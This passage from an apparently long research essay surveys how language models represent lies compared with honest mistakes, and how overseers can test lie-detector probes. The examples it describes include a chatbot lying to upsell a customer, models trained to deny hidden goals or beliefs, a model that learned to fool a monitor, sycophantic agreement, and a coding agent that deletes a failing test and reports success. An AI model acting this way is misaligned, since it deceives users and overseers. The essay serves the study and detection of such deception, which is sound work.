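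A different way of reading the same Llama model gave much better results. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed the model about two dozen descriptions, each followed by the word it described. They then gave it a new description and recorded its activations just before it named the object. These activations were enough to put about 91 percent of objects in the right category.

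They also captured differences of degree. The researchers used them to predict human ratings, such as of animals' speed or size, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 scales. Typicality is not the same as speed or size, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other, but Llama 3 evidently represents many fine differences that the single-word test would miss. Xu and colleagues found the main gaps in colour and texture, and left a fuller study of abstract concepts to later work.

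Work on narrower categories is more mixed. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 everyday things, such as types of dog or types of glass. Given a list of the most familiar types, language models picked the right one of the 187 things 84 to 98 percent of the time. They scored only 38 to 64 percent when choosing among 12 broad groups such as "plant" and "vehicle".

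The broad groups were no easier for the models than the subtypes, though they should have been if models were simply coarser than people. This is probably because a subtype's name often includes the name of its category, as "Christmas tree" does in English. But when the models had to produce their own lists, at most a quarter of their top answers matched people's. When they had to choose which of two types was more typical, the best model was right 61 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

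### Whether scale solves the problem

These findings suggest an argument that coarse categories are a temporary problem. People often write about whether someone lied or was merely wrong, in novels, court reports and apologies. A model that can distinguish the two will predict such writing better. A small model can learn only the distinctions that improve its predictions most, but a larger one with more training text can also learn those that help only slightly. If so, a capable enough model will eventually learn any distinction that people write about.

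Some evidence fits the idea that scale refines a model's categories. Xu and colleagues compared 67 models and found that those with more parameters and training data tended to perform better and to organize concepts in increasingly similar ways. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that between the 3-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, the representation of animals, plants and food improved only a little, while that of events and mental activities improved much more. Mental concepts had more room to improve because they started from a lower level, but the improvement is relevant here because they include lying and believing.

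*Beyond Language* (2026) found that even in larger models, activations still reflect a passage's outward form, such as whether it is in words or mathematical notation, more strongly than the concept in it. The score for concept doubled from 0.10 to 0.20 as the models got larger, but the score for outward form was still between 0.43 and 0.53.

The reply to the argument from scale is that text rarely reveals the speaker's state of mind. Much of what people write is like the customer's warranty claim, which reads the same whether she is lying or mistaken. Novels reveal what their characters believe, but they may teach a model more about how people talk about lies than about how to recognize one. More text of the same kind would add examples without adding the missing information. On this view, scale helps most with distinctions that writing makes explicit, such as breeds of dog, and least with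 those that depend on what someone was thinking.

Emotions are a useful test because people write about them all the time but often don't name them. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities that models give to 135 emotion words to work out which emotions the models treat as special cases of others, as optimism is of joy. The resulting trees grew deeper and more detailed from the 8-billion- to the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

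But when the largest model read short scenes that implied an emotion without naming it, it chose the intended word only 15.2 percent of the time. Its choice was in the correct broad group, out of six such as anger or sadness, 87.1 percent of the time. Many of the 135 emotion words are near-synonyms, so people would often choose the wrong word too. Still, the pattern fits a model that is reliable about broad categories and unreliable within them.

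*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) compares models more directly. Twenty people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 Chinese words on ten dimensions of meaning. The more capable models agreed better with people on eight of the ten, including time, space and causality, but showed no statistically significant improvement on emotion or animacy (how strongly a word suggests a living thing).

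The study covered only five models, and the researchers had to rank them by outside estimates of their size. It also presented the words without context. But the two dimensions that lagged are more closely related to what a speaker feels or intends than most of the eight that improved.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested how clearly 175 concepts could be detected in the activations of one small model, Qwen 3.5-4B. The faintest were narrow subtypes, such as "bird" within "animal", and matters of degree, such as sadness. Broad subjects like physics were among the clearest. Results from one small model can't show whether scale refines categories, but they do show that fine categories can still be hard to find in a recent model.

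All of these models are smaller or older than the best ones now in use, partly because most of the methods need access to activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. The gaps in emotion or typicality may therefore not persist in the newest systems. The evidence that scale refines categories is stronger for distinctions that people spell out in writing than for those that depend on an unstated belief.

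A chatbot's own statements add a further difficulty, because no text written before the phone shop's chatbot existed could describe whether it believed what it told customers. The chatbot would have to apply to itself a distinction that it learned from writing about people. *Post-training*, the later stage that turns a language model into an assistant, can affect how the model represents truth and could lead it to do so. But the people who grade its answers usually see only the answers. If they mark a lie and a mistake as equally wrong, their labels are as coarse as "cat" and "dog".

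## How to test whether a model draws a distinction

Grading lies and mistakes alike makes the phone shop's chatbot more likely to have one category for both, but doesn't guarantee it. The chatbot may have learned the difference from books before anyone graded its answers. To find out, the overseer has to test the chatbot, starting with examples in which lying doesn't always occur alongside another feature that is easier to detect.

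### Cross the distinction with its usual companions

An overseer can test whether a probe detects only falsehood by collecting four kinds of statements: true ones the chatbot believes, true ones it disbelieves, false ones it believes, and false ones it disbelieves. Guesses, which the chatbot neither believes nor disbelieves, need a separate group.

The hardest kind of case to find is a true statement that the chatbot believes is false, like Ibbieta's remark about the cemetery. Suppose the manufacturer removed a phone's waterproof seal after the chatbot's training data ended, so the chatbot still believes that the phone is waterproof. If it tells a customer that the phone isn't waterproof, to sell her a more expensive one, it is lying even though its answer is true.

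Wording can mislead a probe too. Researchers often produce lies by instructing a model to deceive, and a probe may respond to the theme of deception in the text. So the overseer gives half the statements of each kind a context that mentions deception, such as a customer's question about a phone scam, and the other half a neutral one. Three detectors would then have these average scores:

| Kind of statement | Detector of falsehood | Detector of lying | Detector of deception-themed wording |
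|---|---|---|---|
| True and believed (honest and correct) | Low | Low | Medium |
| False and believed (honest mistake) | High | Low | Medium |
| True but disbelieved (a lie that happens to be true) | Low | High | Medium |
| False and disbelieved (ordinary lie) | High | High | Medium |

If the overseer compared only honest, correct answers with ordinary lies, the falsehood detector would get a perfect AUROC of 1 for lying. With equal numbers of all four kinds, it would get 0.5, because half the lies and half the honest statements would be false.

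Published lie detectors often fail tests of this sort. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built sets of examples that reverse the usual link between truth and a feature that tends to accompany it. In one set, a model gets a sum such as 7 + 6 and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer appears in square brackets. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, all but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, meaning they tended to rank wrong answers that followed the instruction as more truthful than right answers that broke it. The remaining probe scored 0.96 on this set but got every case backwards in a different one.

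The researchers then trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to answer incorrectly, and it scored 1.0. But they kept only questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie in their main dataset, so truth and belief coincide there, and the dataset contains no examples of two of the four kinds of statement. The new probe may well detect truth rather than belief, and the overseer can't tell which from its scores on that data.

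A probe meant to detect lying may instead detect the instruction to lie. Suppose a model lies 2 percent of the time when told to be honest and 98 percent of the time when told to deceive. A probe that reads only the instruction would be right 98 percent of the time. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control in which the researchers inserted responses that gave no answer, so there was no difference in lying to detect. Probes still distinguished the two instructions.

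The four-way design is limited because an overseer can cross only the companions she thinks of. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a probe on a model's activations as it answers that follow-up question. When von Klinski and colleagues tried this probe on Google's Gemma 4, it was nearly perfect on all three of their reversed sets, but its AUROC fell to 0.17 when true and false answers both followed an instruction to play a character such as a flat-earther. The probe was presumably still tracking some other companion, which nobody has identified.

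### Probe within the coarse category

A more direct test uses only false statements, half of them lies and half guesses, with the two halves matched for subject and wording. The overseer trains a probe to tell lies from guesses on some of the statements and measures its average loss, in bits, on the rest. Because the halves are equal in size, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each statement, so the probe recovers 1 bit minus its loss. This is the usable information that Hewitt and colleagues defined, with "false statement" as the baseline.

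A probe with a loss of 0.97 bits recovers only 0.03 bits, about the same as a probe that always gives the right label a probability of 51 percent. A probe with a loss of 0.40 bits recovers 0.60 bits, equivalent to always giving the right label a probability of 76 percent. In the second case, the activations contain information that correlates with lying and that falsehood can't explain.

Overconfidence can make a probe seem to recover less information than it does. Suppose a probe picks the right label 80 percent of the time but always assigns its chosen label a probability of 95 percent. Its loss is 0.92 bits, so it seems to recover only 0.08 bits. If it assigned 80 percent instead, its loss would be 0.72 bits and it would recover 0.28 bits. The overseer should therefore adjust the probe's confidence on separate examples before measuring the loss.

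It is also easy to conclude that a model draws a distinction when it doesn't. On a small test set, chance alone can produce a gain of 0.03 bits or more, so the overseer should retrain the probe on shuffled labels to see how large such gains get. If most of the lies concern fees and most of the guesses concern phones, the probe may learn to tell fees from phones instead of lies from guesses. Testing it on subjects absent from its training data would reveal this.

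### Look for subclasses without labels

Overseers often have no reliable labels that separate lies from guesses, but they can still check whether the model's activations divide false statements in some natural way. *Asking without Telling* (Michael, Botha and Tenney, 2020) introduces a method for this, *latent subclass learning*, which needs only the coarse label, such as whether a statement is false.

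The classifier has *N* subclasses, and each gives a case *x* a score *s*<sub>i</sub>(*x*). Only their combination counts towards the coarse label:

*P*(false|*x*) = *S*/(1 + *S*), where *S* = *e*<sup>*s*₁(*x*)</sup> + … + *e*<sup>*s*<sub>N</sub>(*x*)</sup>

If one of three subclasses has a score of 3 and the other two have scores of −3, the probability is about 95 percent whichever subclass has the 3. The label therefore doesn't determine how the classifier divides the false statements, so any division it learns must come mostly from the activations.

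On its own, the classifier may put everything into one subclass, so Michael and colleagues added two penalties. One pushes it to use many subclasses overall, and the other to place each case firmly in one. In an early trial with 32 subclasses, the classifier spread a typical case across about 31 of them when only the first penalty was used, and put every case in the same subclass when only the second was used. With both, it formed the equivalent of seven evenly sized groups, compared with about ten in the human labels.

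Researchers trained classifiers on the activations of two early language models, ELMo and BERT, to separate named entities, such as people, places and dates, from other noun phrases. The ELMo classifier formed a clear group for people. The BERT classifier grouped people with countries and nationalities, but picked out dates better than the ELMo classifier did. Both classifiers separated small numbers, up to about seven, from large ones, but did not separate cardinal numbers like "three" from ordinal numbers like "third", as linguists do.

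The appearance of a familiar category under these conditions is good evidence that the category is prominent in the activations. If a category doesn't appear, that is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't draw the distinction. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human labels, latent subclass learning on BERT scored 0.48, while a probe trained on the full labels scored 0.87, so the activations contained much of the information the method missed. In the phone shop example, the method might divide false statements into those about phones and those about contracts because subject is more prominent than belief.

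Clustering and sparse autoencoders are alternatives with similar limits. Clustering recovered the hidden classes in the image experiments by Yang and colleagues, but on text it tends to pick up whatever varies most, such as vocabulary. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The overseer can search for an entry that is active for lies but not for guesses. If the dictionary has 20,000 entries and a random one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking right, about 20 will look right by luck, so she should choose the entry using half of the examples and test it on the other half.

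### Change the candidate and watch both sides

Suppose one of these searches finds a direction in the activations that seems to mark lying. The overseer can steer the chatbot against that direction and ask it again the questions it lied about and the ones it got wrong by mistake. If the direction controls lying, many of the lies should turn into correct answers, because the chatbot has the right specification. The mistakes should stay the same, because the chatbot doesn't have the right specification for those questions. If the mistakes change too, the direction probably controls something broader, such as how readily the chatbot says yes. Deleting the direction, known as *concept erasure*, is a variant of the same test.

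A push that changes only the chatbot's guesses or only its lies can still mislead if the chatbot was less sure of the answers that changed. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 55 percent when guessing and 95 percent when lying. A push that divides the odds of "yes" by 2.7 lowers these to 31 and 88 percent. This flips the guess but not the lie, even if the push is unrelated to guessing or lying. The overseer should therefore compare answers that started out equally confident, and repeat the test with random directions of the same length.

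If nothing changes on either side, the chatbot may still have the distinction but make little use of it, like the models in the workspace experiments by Chen and colleagues.

### Study which cases the model confuses

An overseer who can't see a model's activations can still learn something from its errors. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a human hierarchy of concepts, such as one that groups species of tree under "trees". For each case, it adds up the probabilities the model gives to the specific answers within each broader concept, then measures how much the uncertainty falls as the concepts get broader.

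For example, a 60–20–20 split between three answers has 1.37 bits of uncertainty. If the answers are three species of tree, grouping them as "trees" removes all of that uncertainty, because the model is certain of the group and unsure only of the species. Grouping removes none of it if the answers belong to three unrelated groups.

The researchers applied this to a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. For images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74 percent of the uncertainty disappeared when those classes were grouped as "people", so most of the classifier's confusion was within that group. This was unusual among its mistakes. The classifier settled on a single class or a single broad group in nearly half of its decisions, but those cases accounted for only 18 percent of its mistakes. Many of its other confusions crossed group boundaries in the human hierarchy. For instance, it confused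 sharks with whales and dolphins, which look similar, but the hierarchy puts sharks under fish and the other two under mammals.

The phone shop's overseer could ask the chatbot to label old customer-service statements as true, lies, mistakes or guesses. Suppose it gives a statement 40 percent for "lie", 35 for "mistake" and 25 for "guess". It has given no probability to "true" and spread it all across the three kinds of falsehood, as a model with a coarse category would. People might be just as unsure about that statement, so she needs their answers for comparison. The method also infers the chatbot's internal representations from its outputs, and a chatbot that labels other people's statements badly might still represent its own lies distinctly.

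Confusions can also reveal concepts that the overseer left out. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and expects moving towards one pole to always take her away from the other. If she dives into the ocean, she gets closer to both, and she can't make sense of this without the concept of depth.

Their test compares two known concepts with a feature that a sparse autoencoder found without labels. Let *z* be the similarity between the known concepts, and let *a* and *b* be their similarities to the feature. The three similarities conflict when *z* and the product *ab* have opposite signs. Suppose a monitor tracks whether the chatbot's answers are false and how confident they are. False answers are usually less confident, so *z* is negative. A feature for lying might have a positive similarity to both falsehood and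 confidence, which would make *ab* positive. The conflict would suggest that a concept is missing from those the monitor tracks.

Parisini and colleagues found such a conflict in a classifier of sarcastic headlines that used only positive and negative sentiment. The conflict shrank when they added the intensity of the sentiment, which is associated with both. The effect appeared only when they weighted the similarities by their influence on the classifier's predictions. It was also barely significant (*p* = 0.049), as was the effect in a second experiment on telling gulls from terns. Even if the method is reliable, it tests for concepts that the model has and the overseer's list lacks, so finding no conflict doesn't show that the model merges lies with mistakes.

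### Why a null result is weak

A test can miss a distinction the model draws because of the probe, the layer it reads or the data used to train it. Better training examples can reveal a distinction that earlier probes missed. In the experiments by von Klinski and colleagues, all the probes were linear and read the same Llama model. When true and false answers followed the same instruction to play a character, three of the earlier probes scored below chance, while the new one had an AUROC of 0.98. The new probe differed mainly in its training data. An overseer with only the weaker probes might have concluded that the model stops distinguishing true from false answers internally whenever it plays a character.

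*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt, the standing instructions used to produce honest and deceptive training examples, explained 70.6 percent of the variation in probe performance, compared with only 2.5 percent for the choice of factual dataset. An overseer whose probe fails should therefore change the instructions before trying a new set of facts.

A poorly chosen alarm threshold can also make a detector fail. Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie about hidden behaviours and measured detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. One kind of probe scored 0.85 on models instructed to lie but only 0.52, close to chance, on the trained liars. Its AUROC on the trained liars was still 0.75, which means it scored a random lie above a random honest answer about three quarters of the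 time. Its balanced accuracy did not reflect this because the threshold had been set on unrelated text.

A null result is stronger evidence if the test succeeds on a *positive control*, a similar case in which the distinction is known to be present. If the test fails there too, its failure elsewhere is weak evidence about the model. Some of the models trained by Cooney and colleagues act on a hidden belief about the user's gender but deny having one. The researchers also produced the same behaviour in ordinary models through instructions alone. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed versions, so the training probably explains its poorer results on the trained ones. Two other detectors were near chance even on the instructed versions, so their failure on the trained ones is uninformative.

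The phone shop's overseer could instruct a copy of the chatbot to lie about phones whose specifications it has, then check that her probe separates those lies from the copy's guesses. If it does, and the probe then finds no such distinction in the chatbot's ordinary answers, she can conclude that any distinction there is harder to read than in the copy, but not that there is none.

### The labelling problem

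A positive control, like most of these tests, needs examples that the overseer can confidently label as lies. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers who study strategic deception don't yet have such examples, for three reasons.

Deception can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be exploiting its owner's beliefs, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what it does when the owner is sceptical would help to tell these apart. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. A harder case is a model trained to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which could be a plan to fool the monitor or a habit that training reinforced.

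Role-play is another source of doubt. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, a model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini's reply included stage directions about its posture and its steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When asked who had probably written prompts like these, Gemini often said an AI safety researcher. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing dialogue for a character who lies, which isn't the same as lying.

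Instructions can also change what a model believes, as Gemini's claim to be Qwen suggests. When told to stop role-playing, Gemini almost always dropped a MASK character but rarely dropped its claim to be Qwen. It dropped that claim easily if the original instruction was to "pretend" to be Qwen. Two instructions that look almost the same to an overseer can therefore produce different results, one a lie and the other a sincere false statement.

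Mislabeled examples can make the wrong detector score higher. Suppose an overseer labels 100 of a chatbot's false statements as lies, though the chatbot believed 30 of them, and compares them with 100 honest, true statements. A perfect lie detector flags only the 70 real lies and has an AUROC of 0.85. A detector of falsehood flags all 100 false statements and scores 1.0. If the overseer chooses by score, she will pick the falsehood detector, which can't separate lies from mistakes.

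### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and think none is enough alone. The simplest is to look for statements the model makes but believes to be false, whatever its intentions. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but the overseer still has to establish what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) adopts this target and accepts several kinds of evidence for a belief, including good performance on training text that the model could predict only by learning the relevant fact.

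Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the ambiguity of role-play by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They chose this definition because a falsehood can harm the user who reads it, whatever produced it. But if an instruction really has changed the model's belief, the definition counts an honest mistake as a lie, and the phone shop's overseer wants to tell the two apart.

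Another workaround is to label answers using the reasoning that a model writes first. If a model writes "I should deny this", there is little doubt that it is lying. But this method labels every lie without such a trace "honest", so a detector that only recognizes written plans to deceive would get a perfect score. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and future models may plan deception without putting it into words.

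Researchers can also train a chosen belief into a model, for instance with invented documents that treat it as fact, and then train the model to deny it. They still have to check that the model adopted the belief, and models often don't adopt implausible ones. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide.

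To train their own models, the researchers kept only examples whose written reasoning showed the intended belief. They then tested whether the belief affected unrelated tasks, such as translating a user's sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The better of their two base models acted on the trained belief in 78 percent of such cases. An earlier model, which other researchers had trained to believe that the user was female, still assumed the user was male 23 percent of the time.

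This checking is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Proving that a model secretly believes something requires detecting its lie by some method, so the only examples that pass are those that some method can detect. In their tests, the best detector was another model that read the written reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because they had selected the models for readable reasoning.

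Another option is to study models that act as well as talk. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports success, its actions contradict its words. But behaviour in realistic settings usually has more possible explanations, and much of it may be reflex. The last workaround is to train detectors on simple lies and hope they generalize. Smith and colleagues say that nobody can confirm this has worked without the missing examples, though they don't claim it will fail.

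They also suggest games in which lying helps a player to win. Two equally skilled models should each win about half of many rounds. If one of them starts to win more often when given a lie detector, the detector is useful, and researchers can learn this without labeling any statements. The detector might succeed by learning which roles in the game give players a reason to lie, so researchers would need to test it on other games too. And if the players rarely make honest mistakes, a detector of falsehoods would help as much as a detector of lies.

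## How language models represent lies, guesses and mistakes

Suppose the phone shop sells two phones, and the chatbot's training data describes both as waterproof. The manufacturer of the second phone has since removed the seal. When customers ask whether each phone is waterproof, the chatbot says yes both times and believes it. The first answer is correct and the second is an honest mistake, but the chatbot has no information about the missing seal, so nothing in its activations can mark the second answer as wrong.

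A probe might still do slightly better than chance, for instance by learning that answers about recent models are more often out of date. It would then be picking out answers that are more likely to be wrong, which wouldn't show that the chatbot had detected an error.

A coarse category in the model's activations is more likely to combine honest mistakes with correct answers than with lies, because the model believes its honest mistakes too. A lie is more likely to share a category with other things that the model says without believing them, such as guesses, lines in a role-play and wrong answers that a user asked for. Someone who grades answers from outside would instead group honest mistakes with lies, because both are false.

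### Why a sincere error leaves so little trace

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked two small open-weight models, Llama 3 and Mistral, about 12,293 facts, such as where a person was born (*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*). For each wrong answer, they blocked the model from using the person's name when it produced the answer, then measured how much its predictions shifted. A large shift meant the model had relied on something it had learned about that person. For example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is using a real association, because the two names often appear together. A small shift meant the answer was close to a guess.

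Probes separated the guess-like errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93, but the AUROCs were only 0.57 to 0.69 for errors based on associations. The models assigned about as much probability to these errors as to correct answers, so that probability did not separate the two (AUROCs of 0.46 and 0.49).

The sorting rule partly explains this, because it selects errors that resemble correct recall in one respect. But the errors also resembled correct recall in parts of the computation that the rule didn't use. Errors based on associations were also more common for famous subjects. They made up 1 percent of Llama's answers about the least-known subjects and 14 percent about the best-known.

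Training also affected the two kinds of error differently. After the researchers trained Llama to decline questions it had guessed at, it declined 82 percent of new questions of that kind. After they trained it to decline questions it had got wrong through associations, it declined only 33 percent of new ones. Training the phone shop's chatbot to admit ignorance might therefore stop many of its guesses but few of its mistakes.

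Some errors are harder to classify because a model can hold the relevant information and still answer wrongly. *HACK* (2025) therefore sorts invented answers by both the model's knowledge and its certainty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes testing such cases by rewording the question without changing its meaning. If a reworded question gets the right answer, the model had the knowledge, but the original wording failed to bring it out.

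The phone shop's chatbot could fail in this way if it said yes when a customer asked whether a phone is waterproof, but gave the right rating when a technician asked about water resistance. The cause might only be that technical wording retrieves the specification and everyday wording doesn't. The result would still look like the lie in the original example, since the chatbot has the right answer and gives a wrong one. An overseer should rule out this cause before treating a contradiction between two answers as a lie.

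### Early mismatches were mostly uncertainty

Researchers noticed that a probe on a model's activations could be right about a fact when the model's answer was wrong, and some described this as lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined how often that description fits. In the paper's example, a model asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent and "no" 20 percent, while a probe gives "yes" only a 10 percent chance of being correct.

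They compared the two methods on three sets of questions, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and divided the disagreements into three types.

- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer confidently, and the probe is unsure.
- **Deception:** the model is confidently wrong, and the probe is confidently right.
- **Heterogeneity:** the model does better on some questions and the probe on others.

Only the second type resembles a lie. The researchers called it "deception" for consistency with earlier work, without claiming that the models intended anything. This type was common on only one of the three datasets, CREAK, a collection of true and false crowdsourced claims. Even there, the probe was often wrong. On the other two datasets, most disagreements arose because the model or the probe was uncertain. Averaging the model's and the probe's predictions beat using the probe alone in four of six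 cases, which suggests that each captured some information that the other did not.

The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on many labelled examples and the models on none. After the researchers trained GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, it answered more accurately than the probe on two of the three sets.

An overseer who had counted every disagreement between a probe and an answer as a lie would mostly have been counting confident guesses. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the proportions may have changed, but a disagreement could still be a lie or a confident guess.

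### Lies compared with the same wrong answers

A better test compares a lie with a sincere error that uses the same words. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) built such a pair from GPT-2, an early language model. One copy learned to answer simple questions correctly, but to give wrong answers when the question began with a trigger word. Another copy, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. If the first copy says the capital of France is Rome, it has also learned that the answer is Paris. The naive liar has learned only "Rome", so its answer is more like an honest mistake.

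Nyoma compared the copies using *residual rank*, which measures how complicated the activations are. The activations for a text form a table with one row for each word or piece of a word. A standard method breaks the table down into simple patterns and gives each a size, *σ*, known as its singular value. Residual rank is the share of the total size that lies outside the eight largest patterns:

*RR* = 1 − (*σ*₁ + … + *σ*₈)/(*σ*₁ + *σ*₂ + …)

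The idea is that more happens in a model's activations when it holds one answer and gives another. Nyoma then repeated the comparison on three ordinary chat models. Their lies came from a role-play instruction, and their other wrong answers were hallucinations in response to questions they couldn't answer.

| Model | Facts | Honest answers | Lies | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 20 | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 (naive liar) |
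| GPT-2 medium | 20 | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 (naive liar) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18 | 0.160 | 0.227 | 0.208 (hallucinations) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 0.198 | 0.279 | 0.227 (hallucinations) |
| Phi-3-mini | 34 | 0.117 | 0.300 | 0.198 (hallucinations) |

In GPT-2, the residual rank of lies was 2.1 to 2.3 times that of the naive liar's identical answers. The naive liar's scores were almost the same as those for honest answers, as expected if sincere errors don't affect the score. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest chat model, the scores for lies and hallucinations overlapped, so a high score could mean either lying or uncertainty. In Phi-3, every lie scored higher than every hallucination.

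The naive-liar control is a good idea, but the trigger weakens it. A text of ten words or word pieces has at most ten patterns, so at most two can fall outside the largest eight. If the trigger adds three pieces, up to five can fall outside. Residual rank could rise just because the trigger makes the lying prompt longer, and the control would miss this because the naive liar's prompt has no trigger. GPT-2 may also have learned some of the right answers before either round of training. The first copy may also be producing a reflex, like the model Smith and colleagues describe, which gives wrong answers to anyone named Alice.

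Nyoma controlled for length in Qwen2.5-1.5B by repeatedly adding the word "Note:" to the honest prompts. All 20 lies still scored higher, although the ratio fell from 1.49 to 1.33. But repeating one word adds fewer new patterns than a varied instruction of the same length, so the padding may not have removed the whole effect of length.

The prompts used to elicit lies from the chat models also shared a template, with instructions to play a fiction game and stay in character. The honest prompts were short, direct questions. A probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science and history perfectly, but it may have learned to detect the fiction game, much as the probes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* detected the instruction to deceive.

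Nyoma tried a second format, a bluffing game in which the model invents its own falsehood. Probes trained on one format and one family of models had an average AUROC of 0.82 on the other format and a different family, which makes it less likely that they were detecting the exact wording. But both formats ask the model to say something false, so a probe could still be responding to the request. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that a detector that was nearly perfect on instructed lies was much closer to chance on spontaneous ones.

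*Telling FIBS* describes a control that keeps the words the same without requiring a lie. One of its models has a hidden goal when it serves "enterprise" users but not "free" ones. It denies the goal to both, so the denial is a lie to enterprise users and true to free users. A probe separated the denials from the model's honest answers about other goals with an AUROC of 0.997 when the denials were lies and 0.745 when they were true.

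The figure of 0.745 suggests the probe responds partly to the topic of the denial. The rise to 0.997 must come from something else, probably the hidden goal or the lie about it. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a model's activations can separate a lie from an identically worded sincere statement, though it comes from one specially trained model.

### Role-play and other disbelieved statements

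Saying something false in a role-play isn't lying, but tests of lie detectors by von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the internal category that is easiest to detect may include both. The researchers gave three models about 100 questions for each of 15 characters, such as an astrologer and a medieval physician. The models answered each question once in character and once as an ordinary assistant.

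A new probe was trained on simple statements and on wrong answers the model was instructed to give, with no role-played characters in the training data. On Llama, it still separated characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones almost perfectly. One direction in the activations therefore covers plain falsehoods, wrong answers given on instruction, and false answers given in role-play.

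The probe's ratings also matched the assistant's beliefs instead of the character's. In one test, the model played someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and the probe still rated the correct answer as more truthful. So the probe appears to detect statements that the model wouldn't make as an ordinary assistant, which include both lies and a villain's dialogue that a user has requested.

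The model may well distinguish the two elsewhere in its activations, because the request for a villain is part of the text, and Nikolaou and colleagues showed that activations almost surely preserve the text. An overseer could combine this probe with a second one that detects role-play, as long as the second also works when a model adopts a character that nobody requested.

### The same components in three tasks

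Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, asked whether lying uses any of the same internal mechanisms as *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering a user more than the model's own assessment supports. If a chatbot agrees with a customer who wrongly believes a phone is waterproof, it may have missed her mistake, or it may have noticed and agreed anyway.

The study looked at *attention heads*, small components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. It compared how each head's output changed in three tasks.

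- **Factual evaluation:** the model judges a statement that is either true or false.
- **Sycophancy:** a user states a belief that is either right or wrong and asks whether it is correct.
- **Instructed lying:** the prompt tells the model either to assert a wrong answer or to answer truthfully.

In twelve open-weight models, the heads that changed most in the first two tasks were largely the same. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 for one task were also in the top 15 for the other. Two unrelated rankings would have about one top-15 head in common. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40 to 87 percent. Pandey also tested instructed lying on seven models, and the top heads for that task overlapped with those for sycophancy by 25 to 74 percent.

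Pandey uses "lying" to mean a signal that separates true from false assertions, regardless of what the model intends. All the measurements come from the end of the prompt, before the model has replied. The signal shared by the first two tasks therefore seems to indicate that a claim in the prompt is false. A model would need that signal to deceive someone deliberately, but it would also need it to correct the customer politely.

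Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy on isolated statements hardly changed, from 69 to 70 percent. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. They do seem to help this model resist a user who is wrong. But the result also means the model doesn't need these heads to evaluate facts, even though they are among the heads that change most when it does.

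The results differed in other models. Qwen3-8B originally agreed with wrong users every time, and silencing its shared heads lowered that rate by 61 percentage points. Its factual accuracy was 50 percent both before and after, about what guessing would give, so this test can't show whether the model kept its knowledge. In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect, though two other interventions on the same signal did. Large models may have enough spare pathways to compensate.

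The same heads can carry different distinctions, so finding shared heads does not show that a model uses a single category. Pandey gave models claims with no correct answer, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, many of the same heads were again among the most active, but the direction they wrote into the activations was almost at right angles to the one for factual errors. The cosine between the two directions was below 0.14, where 0 means they are at right angles and 1 means they are the same. The cosine between sycophancy and factual evaluation averaged 0.43 to 0.81.

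### Truth probes that miss sycophantic lies

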